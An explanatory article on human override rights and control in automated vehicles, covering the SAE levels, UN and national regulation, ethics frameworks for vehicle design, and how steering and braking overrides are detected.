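# Override rights and human control in autonomous vehicle design

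## Who can control an automated vehicle

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or bus in which hardware and software do part or all of the driving. Many are private cars that steer themselves along a motorway while the owner watches the road. Others are robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in an AFP report in The Korea Herald. An override is an input by a person in the vehicle, such as pressing the brake pedal, that takes precedence over the system's actions. Human control is broader and includes everyone who can stop, redirect, restrict or ban the vehicle, some of whom are far away from it.

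Debates about who should have that control often use four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out for medicine in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), and that writers on AI ethics later borrowed. Beneficence is the duty to do good, for example by preventing crashes or giving a blind person a way to travel alone. Non-maleficence is the duty not to cause harm, to people outside the vehicle as much as to those in it. Autonomy is a person's right to make the decisions that are properly theirs. Justice is the fair sharing of benefits and risks. These principles need some adapting before engineers can use them, because a patient's choice mostly affects the patient, while a driver who insists on taking the wheel also affects other people on the road, such as a nearby cyclist.

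### The driving task and the six levels

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from an association of engineers. The standard's central term is the dynamic driving task, which means everything a person or machine has to do, moment by moment, to move a vehicle through traffic. It includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching for other road users, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination or departure time. A robotaxi passenger who types in an address therefore controls the trip but does none of the driving.

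Almost every system works only within its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed it. A domain might be motorways with good lane markings, in slow traffic and fair weather. SAE gives a narrower example of a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The edge of a domain can be blurry. A motorway system that needs visible lane lines may get across a short faded stretch by relying on its map and the car ahead, and call for a human only if the lines stay missing.

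SAE sorts driving automation systems into six levels, which are easiest to understand by asking who must watch the road and who must act when something fails.

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who acts when something fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
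| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Whole driving task, within its domain | System | A person in reserve, usually after an alert |
| 4 | High driving automation | Whole driving task, within its domain | System | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Whole driving task, without a limited domain | System | System |

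At Level 3 and above, the hardware and software form an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task while active, without a person supervising the road. SAE uses "driver assistance" only for Level 1, but in everyday use the phrase also covers Level 2, where most arguments about overrides arise. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the UN's rules for Level 2 systems, which it calls "driver control assistance systems" (DCAS). It leaves responsibility with the driver however capable the system is.

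A level applies to the feature that is switched on, so one car can be at Level 2 on a country road and at Level 3 in a motorway queue ten minutes later. It describes the role that the design gives a person, regardless of what that person does. Someone who negligently stops watching the road while a Level 2 system is active is therefore still the driver. Automatic emergency braking does not count towards any level because it steps in only for a moment, so a car at Level 0 may still brake without its driver's consent. The scheme has drawn enough criticism to prompt a review, *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), but regulators still use it.

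Level 3 and Level 4 differ in how the vehicle responds to problems. At Level 3, the system issues a transition demand (SAE's term is "request to intervene") and keeps driving for at least several seconds to give the fallback user time to respond. The fallback user is a person who may look away from the road but must take over when alerted. At Level 4, the vehicle must be able to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means reaching a safer state by itself when it cannot go on and nobody takes over. The vehicle usually stops. Depending on what has broken and where, it may stop in its lane, move to the hard shoulder or return to the depot. Some Level 3 systems can also perform this manoeuvre when there is a clear shoulder next to them, but they remain at Level 3 because they cannot do it every time.

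### Three trips

A commuter who switches on a Level 2 system on the motorway remains the driver for the whole trip. Braking, accelerating, steering or changing gear overrides the system, and under UNECE's rules the assistance may never limit the driver's ability to intervene. The system may stay on after an override, but once it is deactivated the driver must do everything. If the commuter's attention lapses, the system gives warnings and, if the commuter doesn't respond, stops the car. Nobody advises or steers remotely, and police stop the car by signalling to the driver, as with any other car. The manufacturer exercised its control earlier, when it set the conditions in which the assistance would work, and in countries that apply these rules an approval authority had to accept the design before the car went on sale. At the end of the trip, the commuter may get out and hold down a button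 on the key fob while the car parks itself, and releasing the button stops the car. SAE International counts the commuter as a remote driver while doing this, even from perhaps two metres away.

In a car with a Level 3 traffic-jam system, the same commuter drives onto the motorway, meets a queue and turns the system on. The commuter is now a fallback user and can read a message. A few kilometres on, emergency crews are directing all traffic to the exit after a crash. The system cannot handle this, so it issues a transition demand and the commuter becomes the driver again. If the commuter is asleep and does not respond, a separate function of the vehicle may bring it to a controlled stop, possibly in its lane. Some failures come with no alert. SAE expects a fallback user to react to a burst tyre that pulls the car to the left, because anyone in the seat would feel it, but not to notice that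 the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

SAE's definitions allow a fallback user to sit outside the vehicle and take over by remote link. But according to *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary that compares terms across legal systems, the new UN rules on automated driving systems recognise only a fallback user inside the vehicle.

A robotaxi trip has no driver or fallback user on board. A fleet dispatcher puts the vehicle into service. The passenger chooses the destination and may be able to ask the vehicle to pull over early, but has little other control. Even if a Level 4 vehicle has a steering wheel, its manufacturer may design it to prevent the person behind the wheel from taking over, and SAE International cites crash risk as the reason. EU rules also provide for an "on-board operator", a staff member who rides along and can request a minimal risk manoeuvre or confirm certain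 low-speed moves but does not drive.

Remote staff matter most when a robotaxi gets stuck. If it meets roadworks that are not on its map, a remote assistant can look through the cameras and supply a new path, which the ADS then drives along. If it stops for a large object in its lane, the assistant may see that the object is an empty bag and give permission to go on. Both are examples of remote assistance, in which the ADS performs the whole driving task throughout. In remote driving, a person outside the vehicle steers and brakes it in real time, for instance to bring a broken-down delivery vehicle back to its yard. News coverage tends to confuse the two, though regulators generally try to distinguish them. *Automated Driving Roles* records that California's 2026 rules treat remote drivers and remote assistants as separate jobs with separate duties.

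Police officers and firefighters have authority over a robotaxi but usually have no controls for operating it. Under the 1968 UN road traffic convention, the instructions of an official directing traffic take precedence over signs, signals and the ordinary traffic rules. But if an officer tells drivers over a loudspeaker to ignore a stop sign, SAE does not consider the officer any kind of driver. It treats the instruction as a change in the conditions that the automated driving system senses. In practice, the officer's power therefore depends on whether the system recognises the instruction or a remote assistant is available to interpret it. The new UN rules call such officials "road-safety agents" but do not define the term.

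The manufacturer and the authorities can act on every vehicle of a type at once, without being at the scene. Under the UN rules, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in service and take remedial action. An approval authority can suspend or withdraw its approval.

Control and legal responsibility do not always belong to the same person, as is clear when the driver's seat is empty. US federal safety standards define the driver as the occupant immediately behind the steering control, so a vehicle without a steering control has no driver under that definition. Florida and Texas both deem the ADS to be the operator while it is engaged, though in Texas the traffic ticket generally goes to the owner or to the company with the commercial authorisation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an "authorised self-driving entity" responsible for how the vehicle behaves, but the full authorisation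 regime has not yet started. *Automated Driving Roles* gives all of these examples, and its long table of terms suggests that lawmakers have not settled on one answer.

### Who makes the rules

Much of the technical law begins at the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) in Geneva, which works under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement use type approval, in which an authority must approve a design before anyone sells it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which produces "global technical regulations". Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* describes these as harmonised standards that become binding only when a country writes them into its own law.

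WP.29's rules on automated driving systems consist of UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 agreement and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under the 1998 agreement. They apply to Levels 3 to 5, and the benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, monitoring in service, and a safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The votes took place on 24 June 2026. The global text entered the 1998 agreement's registry the same day, with twelve parties in favour and three abstaining, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force in early December 2026. The United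 Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July, and it will be adopted after six months, with immediate effect, unless more than one-fifth of them object. AFP gives the number of parties as 62, so blocking it would take thirteen objections by the end of January 2027. That looks unlikely, since more than half the parties voted in June and all of them agreed. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the wait as roughly one month, which does not fit the treaty procedure. An earlier regulation on automated lane keeping came into force exactly six months after notice, according to the treaty records of the United Nations (2020).

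The text can still change after adoption. WP.29 has extended its working group's mandate by three years, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group's topics include how to deactivate an ADS and how a vehicle should switch from an ADS to driver assistance. These questions are still open, and they directly affect who is in control.

The European Union builds UN regulations into its own type-approval system, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which predates UN Regulation No. 185, sets out how a manufacturer gets approval for the driving system of a fully automated vehicle.

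In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the design and performance of vehicles, while the states regulate human drivers and the operation of vehicles on their roads. NHTSA sets out this division in its guidance to state legislatures. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, rather than obtaining type approval. NHTSA also leads the US delegation at WP.29. Its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) requests public comments on the draft and explains that each party that votes in favour is expected to start incorporating some or all of the text into national law, or to give written notice of why it cannot. Until the United States incorporates the text into its law, a robotaxi company's vehicles must meet the existing federal standards, and the company needs a state's permission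 to operate them. California, for example, issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and opening a service to the public.

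## How an ethical principle becomes a vehicle requirement

An approval authority cannot measure respect for autonomy on a test track, so the principle has to be translated into something the authority can measure, such as how long a car takes to stop after a passenger presses a button. This translation takes several steps, and at each one somebody makes a choice that the principle leaves open.

### From principle to evidence

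To apply the principle of autonomy, designers start with a norm, which states what people in traffic are entitled to, such as "the occupant can end the trip". They turn the norm into a design requirement, which describes a property of the vehicle, such as a stop control within reach of every seat. The requirement needs a criterion that an inspector can check, for instance that the vehicle is standing in a safe place within 60 seconds of the request. Engineers then choose a test and run it. The evidence consists of the test results and the records from vehicles in public use.

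The table applies the same steps to one example of each principle. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any regulation or guideline. "Miss rate" means the share of pedestrians that a detector fails to find.

| Step | Autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm for road traffic | The occupant can end the trip | The vehicle leaves room for other people's mistakes | A blind person can travel alone | Children get the same protection as adults |
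| Design requirement | A stop control within reach of every seat | The vehicle slows down where parked vehicles could hide a pedestrian | Spoken and tactile guidance from kerb to kerb | The detector finds children as reliably as adults |
| Measurable criterion | Standing in a safe place within 60 seconds, in 95 of 100 requests | No contact with a dummy that steps out 15 metres ahead, in 50 runs | Nine of ten blind testers finish a trip without help | Miss rate for children at most one percentage point above the rate for adults |
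| Test | Track test with occupants of different heights and strength | Track test with a dummy behind a parked van | Supervised trips on city streets | Labelled recordings of both groups, by day and by night |
| Evidence | Stopping times; failed requests and complaints in service | Test logs; collisions and near misses in service | Completion records; interviews with the testers | Miss rates with margins of error; a rerun by outsiders |

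The autonomy column already contains several decisions. Its norm lets the passenger end the trip but not take over the driving. Another team could have written "the occupant can take the wheel", which also respects autonomy but leads to a very different vehicle. The words "in a safe place" serve non-maleficence rather than autonomy, because a car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway has ended the trip but created a hazard. The 60-second limit may suit a city but not a motorway where the next exit is ten kilometres away. There, the team has to accept a stop on the hard shoulder, allow more time or keep the service off motorways.

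A vehicle can also pass its tests without fulfilling the principle behind them. Nine of ten blind testers might finish their trips, for example, even though the service never operates in the districts where most of the city's blind people live. So somebody has to check which principle each requirement serves, and whether the requirements under each principle together protect what it was meant to protect.

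### How far the official guidelines go

Germany was early to try turning ethical principles into vehicle requirements. Its transport ministry, BMVI, appointed fourteen people under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge. They included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Their report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains twenty rules. According to Traffic Technology Today, the German cabinet adopted an action plan to implement the results.

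Most of the rules are norms. Rule 2, for example, makes licensing justifiable only if automated driving promises less harm than human driving. A few are close to design requirements. Under rule 16, it must always be clear whether the person or the system is responsible for control, and this division should be recorded, so the vehicle needs an unambiguous display and a data logger. Rule 19 requires the vehicle to reach a "safe condition" in an emergency without human help, much like the minimal risk manoeuvre. Rule 9 prohibits distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident.

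Rule 7 shows what can go wrong when a norm has to become a program. It requires systems to accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to a person. The commission recognised that people could still get hurt, for example if the damaged property were a road tanker that spilled its oil or equipment whose loss cut the power to a whole city. It kept the rule because programmers could implement it with existing technology and it would reduce harm in most cases. The choice seems defensible, although the rule is cruder than the judgement it replaces.

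*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020), written by fourteen experts advising the European Commission, adds dignity, responsibility, solidarity and inclusive deliberation to the usual four ethical principles. Its 20 recommendations build on these principles and cover road safety, data and algorithms, and responsibility, with separate tasks for manufacturers and operators, policymakers, and researchers.

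Recommendation 1 is close to a measurable criterion. Automated vehicles must not cause more physical harm than conventional driving, and no category of road user, such as cyclists, may face greater risk. The comparison applies to each new model and each update, so a manufacturer cannot use a good average to hide an unsafe vehicle. Benefits such as cleaner air or lighter traffic cannot compensate for extra injuries.

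Recommendation 1 does not specify the benchmark, and Bonnefon and colleagues explain why doing so is hard. Deaths and injuries are rare per million kilometres driven. Partly automated functions mostly operate on motorways, where crashes are less common anyway, and test vehicles often drive in good weather. Automated cars may also have modern safety equipment unrelated to automation. Conclusive statistics could take decades, so they want regulators to look at near-collisions, sudden braking and lane deviations as well. They leave it to policymakers to define a standard set of benchmarks.

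Recommendation 5 turns the principle of justice into a nearly complete vehicle requirement. If cyclists' share of road deaths is larger than their share of time on the road, and cars are involved in many of those deaths, policymakers could require manufacturers to show how their vehicles reduce the ratio of the first share to the second, perhaps by slowing near cyclists and giving them more space. Bonnefon and colleagues add that the vehicle must be able to recognise cyclists reliably and that the total harm to other groups must not rise above its present level. With these conditions, an engineer would know roughly what to build and a regulator would know what to ask for.

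A committee of researchers and industry experts took rights as its starting point. Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *AI4People*, connect rights such as self-determination, life and equality to seven requirements, which they took from an EU expert group on AI:

- control and supervision by people
- safety, including resistance to faults and hacking
- protection of personal data
- openness about how the system works
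- fair treatment and access for everyone
- benefits for society and the environment
- ways to establish who must answer for what happens

On human control, Lütge and colleagues advise companies to offer a training mode for a driver's first kilometres and to make an override available on conditions that depend on the level of automation. Policymakers should settle which override functions are legitimate. Lütge and colleagues do not fix how many seconds a driver needs to take over, because experts do not agree on it. Until they do, each company should document why it chose its own figure. This is a sensible stopgap, though it means an inspector has to judge an explanation instead of checking a number.

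The International Organization for Standardization deliberately went less far in ISO 39003, *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023). The standard gives designers a framework of purpose, values, principles and process, and a list of situations to consider, from changing lanes to yielding to emergency vehicles and unavoidable collisions, but it sets no requirements for what the vehicle should do in any of them. A company can choose to certify itself against the guidance, but this only means that it considered the questions, so two companies could both certify themselves honestly and sell vehicles that behave in opposite ways. The standard applies only to Level 5, which excludes cars with driver assistance and robotaxis that work within a limited area.

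An inspector with all these documents would still not have enough numbers to work from, or any procedure for deciding whether a vehicle that does well on one principle and badly on another should go into service.

### PRAISE: arguing that a service is acceptable

*A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) describes such a procedure, designed at the University of York. It adapts the assurance case, which works like a safety case but can be used to argue for properties other than safety. Britain's offshore industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, and other high-risk industries use them too. The York template, called PRAISE for "principles-based ethics assurance", replaces "safe" with "ethically acceptable".

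A PRAISE argument is structured as a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and the evidence for those claims at the bottom. Critics can point to the exact branch they find weak, which is harder to do with a company's general statement of values.

The top-level claim is that using the system, for its purpose and in its setting, is ethically acceptable. Porter and colleagues define this to mean that no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it, a definition that comes from the social contract tradition in philosophy. The word "reasonably" matters because somebody will object to any robotaxi service, and an objection counts only if it rests on a reason that the others affected, who have interests of their own, ought to accept.

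The justice argument directly supports the top claim and draws on the other three principles. The beneficence branch produces a table of who gains what, the non-maleficence branch a table of who bears which remaining risks, and the autonomy branch a table of whose choices the system constrains. The team then uses these tables to argue that the overall distribution of benefits, risks and constraints is fair. Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary robotaxi service that takes people from a city's main railway station to addresses in an area five miles wide.

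For beneficence, the team lists everyone who might benefit: passengers, pedestrians and residents, workers, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. It needs evidence of how likely each benefit is, how much it matters to that group and whether it will last. Trial data might show that journeys get cheaper, but the team has to ask passengers how much they care about cheaper journeys. If the team promises residents better air, someone has to keep measuring air quality after the launch.

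Non-maleficence similarly requires the team to have evidence of each hazard's likelihood and severity, and evidence that the hazard stays under control for as long as the service runs. Besides crashing, the vehicle may reduce a pedestrian's privacy with its cameras, make them anxious about crossing in front of it, or reduce a taxi driver's income. Ordinary safety engineering has methods for the physical hazards, but Porter and colleagues say that how to measure the others, and how much of them to tolerate, are open research questions.

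The autonomy branch separates rational control from physical control. Rational control means that the service does not manipulate or deceive people, that it responds to considerations they would endorse, and that they can give informed consent or opt out. For instance, a passenger travelling alone at night might not want the vehicle to pick up a drunken stag party. Some of the evidence for rational control has to come from talking to passengers and other road users while the design can still change. Pedestrians cannot formally consent at every crossing, so a trustworthy regulator may consent for them.

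Physical control means that people can stop or avoid a malfunctioning vehicle. Besides providing a button, the team must show that people can reach it and have the time, knowledge and skill to use it. Where a manual override is impossible, the vehicle needs an automatic way to stop safely. Porter and colleagues suggest that a robotaxi might do better to stop first and hand over control afterwards, so that the occupants don't take the blame for a crash they could hardly have prevented.

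With the three tables complete, the team turns to justice. It first looks for combinations that nobody should have to accept, such as bearing risk with no benefit, or with very little benefit and no compensation. Pedestrians could easily be in that position, and so could taxi drivers who lose their jobs. Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that the service should not start if the team cannot remove such a combination. Next, the team checks whether the service would deepen existing inequalities. It might be convenient for most passengers but unusable for people in wheelchairs, or leave poorer residents with a longer walk to affordable transport.

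In the last step, experts from several disciplines and representatives of the affected groups negotiate over the tables. They move back and forth between their intuitions about the case, ethical principles, and technical, legal and financial facts, proposing changes until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium and associate it closely with John Rawls. The group might agree, for example, that the council will publish air-quality data and re-evaluate the service if quality falls below a set level. Porter and colleagues want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to take part so that the richest participants do not simply get their way.

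Transparency supports every branch. It covers what the vehicle does and why people designed it that way. If a fleet keeps failing to hand over to human operators at certain places, investigators may need to know whether someone changed the training data, and why.

The robotaxi example is hypothetical, and in 2023 Porter and colleagues acknowledged that many of the measures and thresholds a real case would need did not yet exist. A team using PRAISE will find out where it needs a number but will have to get that number elsewhere. Porter and colleagues also left the question of who is responsible to a separate argument.

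### Keeping the ethics intact during engineering

In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander present an earlier method that approaches the problem from the engineers' side. They want the developer to show that the finished vehicle still reflects the chosen ethical principles. They do not prescribe those principles, though they assume compliance with human rights law. They separate "engineering ethics", the professional conduct of the people who build the vehicle, from "implemented ethics", how the vehicle's behaviour balances one risk against another.

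Menon and Alexander base their case for a written argument on British safety law, which requires developers to reduce a system's overall risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Several designs can meet that standard while exposing different people to danger. For example, a more sensitive detector is less likely to miss a pedestrian, but it also makes the car brake suddenly for objects that are not there more often, which can cause a collision. The law may allow either setting, so somebody at the company chooses. Menon and Alexander point out that engineers have had no standard place to record the ethical reasons for such a choice.

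They propose recording it as a risk profile, an explicit policy for trading risks off against each other. Two of the profiles they discuss are "fairness in improvement", which aims to reduce all risks by the same amount, and "fairness in outcome", which aims to bring all risks to the same level. Suppose a first design would injure eight pedestrians and four passengers a year, and the available improvements can prevent four injuries. Fairness in improvement would prevent two injuries in each group, leaving six pedestrians and two passengers injured. Fairness in outcome would leave four of each injured. Both designs injure eight people in total, so a regulator who sees only the total cannot tell them apart.

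Once the developer has a profile, the rest is a matter of tracing it. The full argument has five main claims:

- The developers followed a proper code of conduct.
- They specified ethics that fit the law and public expectations in the place of use.
- The intent survived translation into design requirements.
- The finished vehicle meets the ethical requirements.
- The developers find and correct conflicts that appear later.

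The evidence consists of audit records, public consultations, test results and links from each requirement to its test. When problems arise, the team returns to an earlier phase. If the vehicle fails an ethical test, the team goes back to the requirements. If new behaviour on the road violates those requirements, the team asks again what people expect of the vehicle. Serious concerns about the developers' conduct can end the project.

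Menon and Alexander's method is neutral about ethical principles, which makes it easier for a company to adopt but weaker as a safeguard. A developer who favours passengers over pedestrians could build a consistent case for doing so if law and social norms allowed it, although Menon and Alexander insist on telling both groups. In a PRAISE argument, the same developer would have to defend the choice to representatives of the pedestrians, but PRAISE gives less guidance on how to implement the resulting decision in software. Developers could combine the two fairly well, using PRAISE to decide what is acceptable and Menon and Alexander's claims to check that the engineers delivered it. The UN's new rules for automated driving systems rely on a safety case, so manufacturers will have a document to which they could attach such an argument.

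### Opposite rules from the same principles

Two competent teams, each designing a private Level 4 car, could appeal to the same four principles and reach different designs without either making an obvious mistake. One team fits a steering wheel that the occupant can use at any moment. It argues that people have a right to make their own decisions, that a human may be able to prevent a crash if the system fails, that many owners would enjoy driving, and that ordinary people should not have to depend on a manufacturer's software. The other team leaves out the wheel and fits a stop button. It argues that an occupant who is out of practice could injure a cyclist who had no say, that the button still lets people get out, that a cabin without driving controls may suit people who cannot drive, and that an owner's whims should not put bystanders at risk.

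The BMVI commission wrote that no ethical rule always puts safety before freedom. It said drivers must keep the right to decide whether to get into their car when tired, and compared a car that refuses to start with a care robot that forces patients to take their medicine. Christoph Lütge and colleagues, however, would limit the override when a driver is impaired, for instance by alcohol. Lütge worked on both documents, and in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* he explains why nobody should be forced to give up control of their car. The positions are compatible, because a drunk driver is more dangerous than a mildly tired one, and taking over from a working system is different from starting an ordinary car. But the principles did not distinguish these cases. Doing so requires facts about risk and a judgement of how much risk a person's freedom is worth.

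The standard for allowing vehicles on the road can be disputed in the same way. Suppose an automated car halves injuries to car occupants but slightly raises injuries to cyclists. The car has a positive balance of risks as the BMVI commission's rule 2 is worded, but it fails Bonnefon and colleagues' Recommendation 1. A strict standard could also lead to more deaths by delaying automated vehicles. Menon and Alexander cite an estimate that introducing them as soon as they are slightly safer than conventional vehicles would prevent 500,000 deaths over fifty years, compared with a more cautious policy, but they object that such a total doesn't show who dies.

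Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) found the same difficulty in everyday driving. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, they drew on work on meaningful human control and interviewed 18 specialists about which human reasons an automated vehicle should respond to. The specialists watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking, the opposite lane is empty and the passenger has an important meeting. The specialists consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rules. Suryana and colleagues concluded that a vehicle should be able to depart from a rule, within limits, when strictly obeying it would undermine important values.

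Bonnefon and colleagues also allow a vehicle to break a traffic rule for safety or another basic ethical interest, but not for comfort or efficiency. They would not accept the meeting as a reason, so a programmer who followed their advice might keep the car behind the cyclist for longer. The interviews are better evidence of how specialists reason than of what the public would accept. Thirteen of the 18 participants were based in the Netherlands or the United States, the researchers began recruiting in their own professional networks, and nobody took part as a representative of cyclists.

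Some critics see little use in ethical principles for AI. Luke Munn calls them meaningless because their terms are vague and the principles conflict with one another, isolated because engineers ignore them, and toothless because nobody enforces them. Porter and colleagues reply that a good framework defines its terms and includes a step for trade-offs, and that regulators are starting to build principles into their guidance. Porter and colleagues don't claim that principles are sufficient, or even that these four are necessary.

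That modest defence seems right. Principles do rule out some designs, such as a robotaxi whose passengers can neither stop it nor call for help, which fails on any sensible reading of autonomy. But somebody still has to choose among the designs that remain. Lütge and colleagues want legislators to decide which rights come first in a conflict, after consulting the people concerned. The BMVI commission likewise assigned decisions about safety and freedom to a democratic process that respects fundamental rights. A public decision binds every manufacturer in the country and gives voters someone to hold responsible, though two countries may well decide differently. For choices too small for a legislature, Menon and Alexander's written reasons at least let outsiders find the assumption that turned out to be wrong.

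The negotiation in PRAISE is harder to rely on because it may never end in agreement. Any group can hold out for more and call its objection reasonable. If the service does not start as a result, the city keeps its present traffic and the risks of human drivers, to which Menon and Alexander note that pedestrians never explicitly consented either. A fair procedure would have to treat human driving as one of the options under review.

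Even so, the tables would help the two teams with their disagreement over the steering wheel. The team that included it would have to list cyclists as people put at risk by sudden takeovers, and say what cyclists get in return. The team that left it out would have to show how an occupant escapes from a malfunctioning car that doesn't respond to the stop button. Much of their disagreement would then be about a factual question, namely how often people who take over from an automated system prevent a crash and how often they cause one.

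## How a driver takes control back

When a driver turns the wheel of a car that is steering itself, sensors measure the force applied. The system gives up control only after its software determines that the driver meant to turn the wheel. The UN rules leave manufacturers much of the decision about how hard and for how long the driver must push.

### From the hands to the wheels

Suppose a car with a Level 3 automated lane keeping system is driving itself along a motorway at 100 km/h when a ladder falls off a van ahead. At Level 3 the driver is allowed to look away from the road, but this one happens to look up in time and steers left.

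In a typical car, turning the wheel twists a short metal bar in the steering column, and a sensor uses the twist to measure torque, or turning force. Because this sensor cannot distinguish a hand from a knee, many cars also have a sensor in the rim that detects hands and a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. Sensors in the pedals measure how far or how hard the driver presses.

Software compares the driver's push on the steering wheel with a threshold, which usually combines a force and a duration, such as 20 newtons (about the weight of 2 kilograms) at the rim for two-tenths of a second. If the push stays below the threshold, the steering motor keeps the car on its planned path. If the push exceeds it, the software may check other evidence, such as the position of the driver's hands and eyes, before treating the push as deliberate.

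The software then reduces the system's authority, meaning its share of the steering. Cutting it to zero at once can be dangerous. If the motor was holding the car straight against a crosswind, the car would lurch when the motor's torque stopped, and the driver would have to correct for that while avoiding the ladder. Engineers may prefer to fade the torque out over a few tenths of a second.

Finally, the driver needs to know that the system has switched off. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, the symbol for an active system must disappear when the system switches off. The car must also sound a warning, unless it already sounded one while asking the driver to take over. A driver who missed these signals might steer round the ladder and then let go of the wheel, expecting the car to carry on by itself.

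### Accidental and ignored overrides

The software can fail to detect the driver's intent in two ways. In an accidental override, a knee or a sleeve pushes the wheel and the system gives up control although the driver didn't intend to take over. In an ignored override, the driver tries to take over but the system keeps steering. Raising the threshold for detecting an override makes accidental overrides rarer but ignored ones more common.

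In an invented example, a carmaker records 1,000 accidental pushes on the wheel and 1,000 deliberate ones. Both follow a bell curve, with the accidental pushes averaging 10 newtons with a standard deviation of 5, and the deliberate ones averaging 35 newtons with a standard deviation of 10. The table gives the number of errors at three possible thresholds and shows how sharply one kind of error can rise as the other falls.

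| Threshold | Accidental overrides | Ignored overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 15 newtons | 159 | 23 |
| 20 newtons | 23 | 67 |
| 25 newtons | 1 | 159 |

Someone has to judge how bad ignoring a driver is compared with giving way by accident, because the measurements alone cannot settle the threshold. If both errors are equally bad, 20 newtons is the best of the three thresholds, with 90 errors in total. If ignoring a driver is ten times as bad, the carmaker should choose 15 newtons. If giving way by accident is five times as bad, 25 newtons is slightly better than 20.

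How easily a driver should be able to override the system depends on what the driver is doing. With Level 2 driver assistance, the driver is supposed to be watching the road, so an accidental override usually does little harm, while ignoring a deliberate one prevents the only person who can correct the system's mistakes from doing so. With a Level 3 system, the driver may be reading, and if they accidentally switch the system off with a knee, the car may have nobody steering it.

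Requiring a longer push on the steering wheel before the driver regains control filters out accidental knocks, which tend to be brief. But a driver who is swerving to avoid something also has to wait, and at 100 km/h the car travels about eight metres during a delay of three-tenths of a second.

Better evidence, such as where the driver is looking, can reduce both errors at once. Suppose that drivers are looking at the road during 900 of the 1,000 deliberate pushes but only 100 of the accidental ones, and that they push equally hard wherever they are looking. The carmaker could set the threshold at 15 newtons for drivers who are watching the road and 25 for those who are not. There would then be 17 accidental overrides and 36 ignored ones, compared with 23 and 67 at a fixed threshold of 20 newtons. The remaining errors would be spread unevenly, though. A driver who grabs the wheel while looking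 down, perhaps because a passenger has screamed, would have a 16% chance of getting no response.

### The rules for automated lane keeping

Under UNECE Regulation No. 157, a driver's steering input overrides the system's steering when it exceeds a "reasonable threshold designed to prevent unintentional override". The manufacturer must specify the threshold as a force and a duration, vary it according to whether the driver is attentive, and justify the choice to the technical service, which carries out the approval tests. A driver counts as attentive if the car confirms that they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the rear-view mirrors, or moving their head in a way directed mainly towards driving. The regulation does not set a figure for the force, so the effort needed to override may differ considerably between approved cars.

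If the driver is holding the wheel and steers hard enough, the whole system switches off. The driver then has control of the brakes and accelerator as well as the steering, even if they meant to take over only the steering.

The driver's braking takes precedence over the system's when it would slow the car more. If the system is braking at 3 metres per second squared, pressing the pedal hard enough for 5 makes the car brake at 5, but pressing only hard enough for 2 leaves it braking at 3. Holding a stationary car with any of its brakes also counts as an override.

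A driver who brakes while holding the wheel switches the system off. If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the system keeps steering and issues a transition demand, provided the press was too firm to be accidental. This seems sensible, because a driver who stamps on the brake in alarm may not yet be ready to steer.

A manufacturer may let the accelerator override the system's speed control but does not have to, and pressing it must not make the system breach the regulation. The system must still keep a safe distance while it is active, so a driver with no hands on the wheel cannot use the pedal to make it tailgate. Pressing the pedal firmly or switching on the indicator triggers a transition demand. As with the brake, overriding the system with the accelerator switches it off if the driver is holding the wheel.

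The driver can also use a dedicated off switch, which must stay visible while the system is active. UNECE requires protection against accidental use, for example through a double press, and a way to ensure that the driver is holding the steering wheel when switching the system off. A manufacturer can meet the second requirement by putting the switch on the wheel. Only the driver inputs listed in the regulation may turn the system off. Unbuckling the seat belt, for instance, triggers a transition demand, and the car keeps driving in the meantime.

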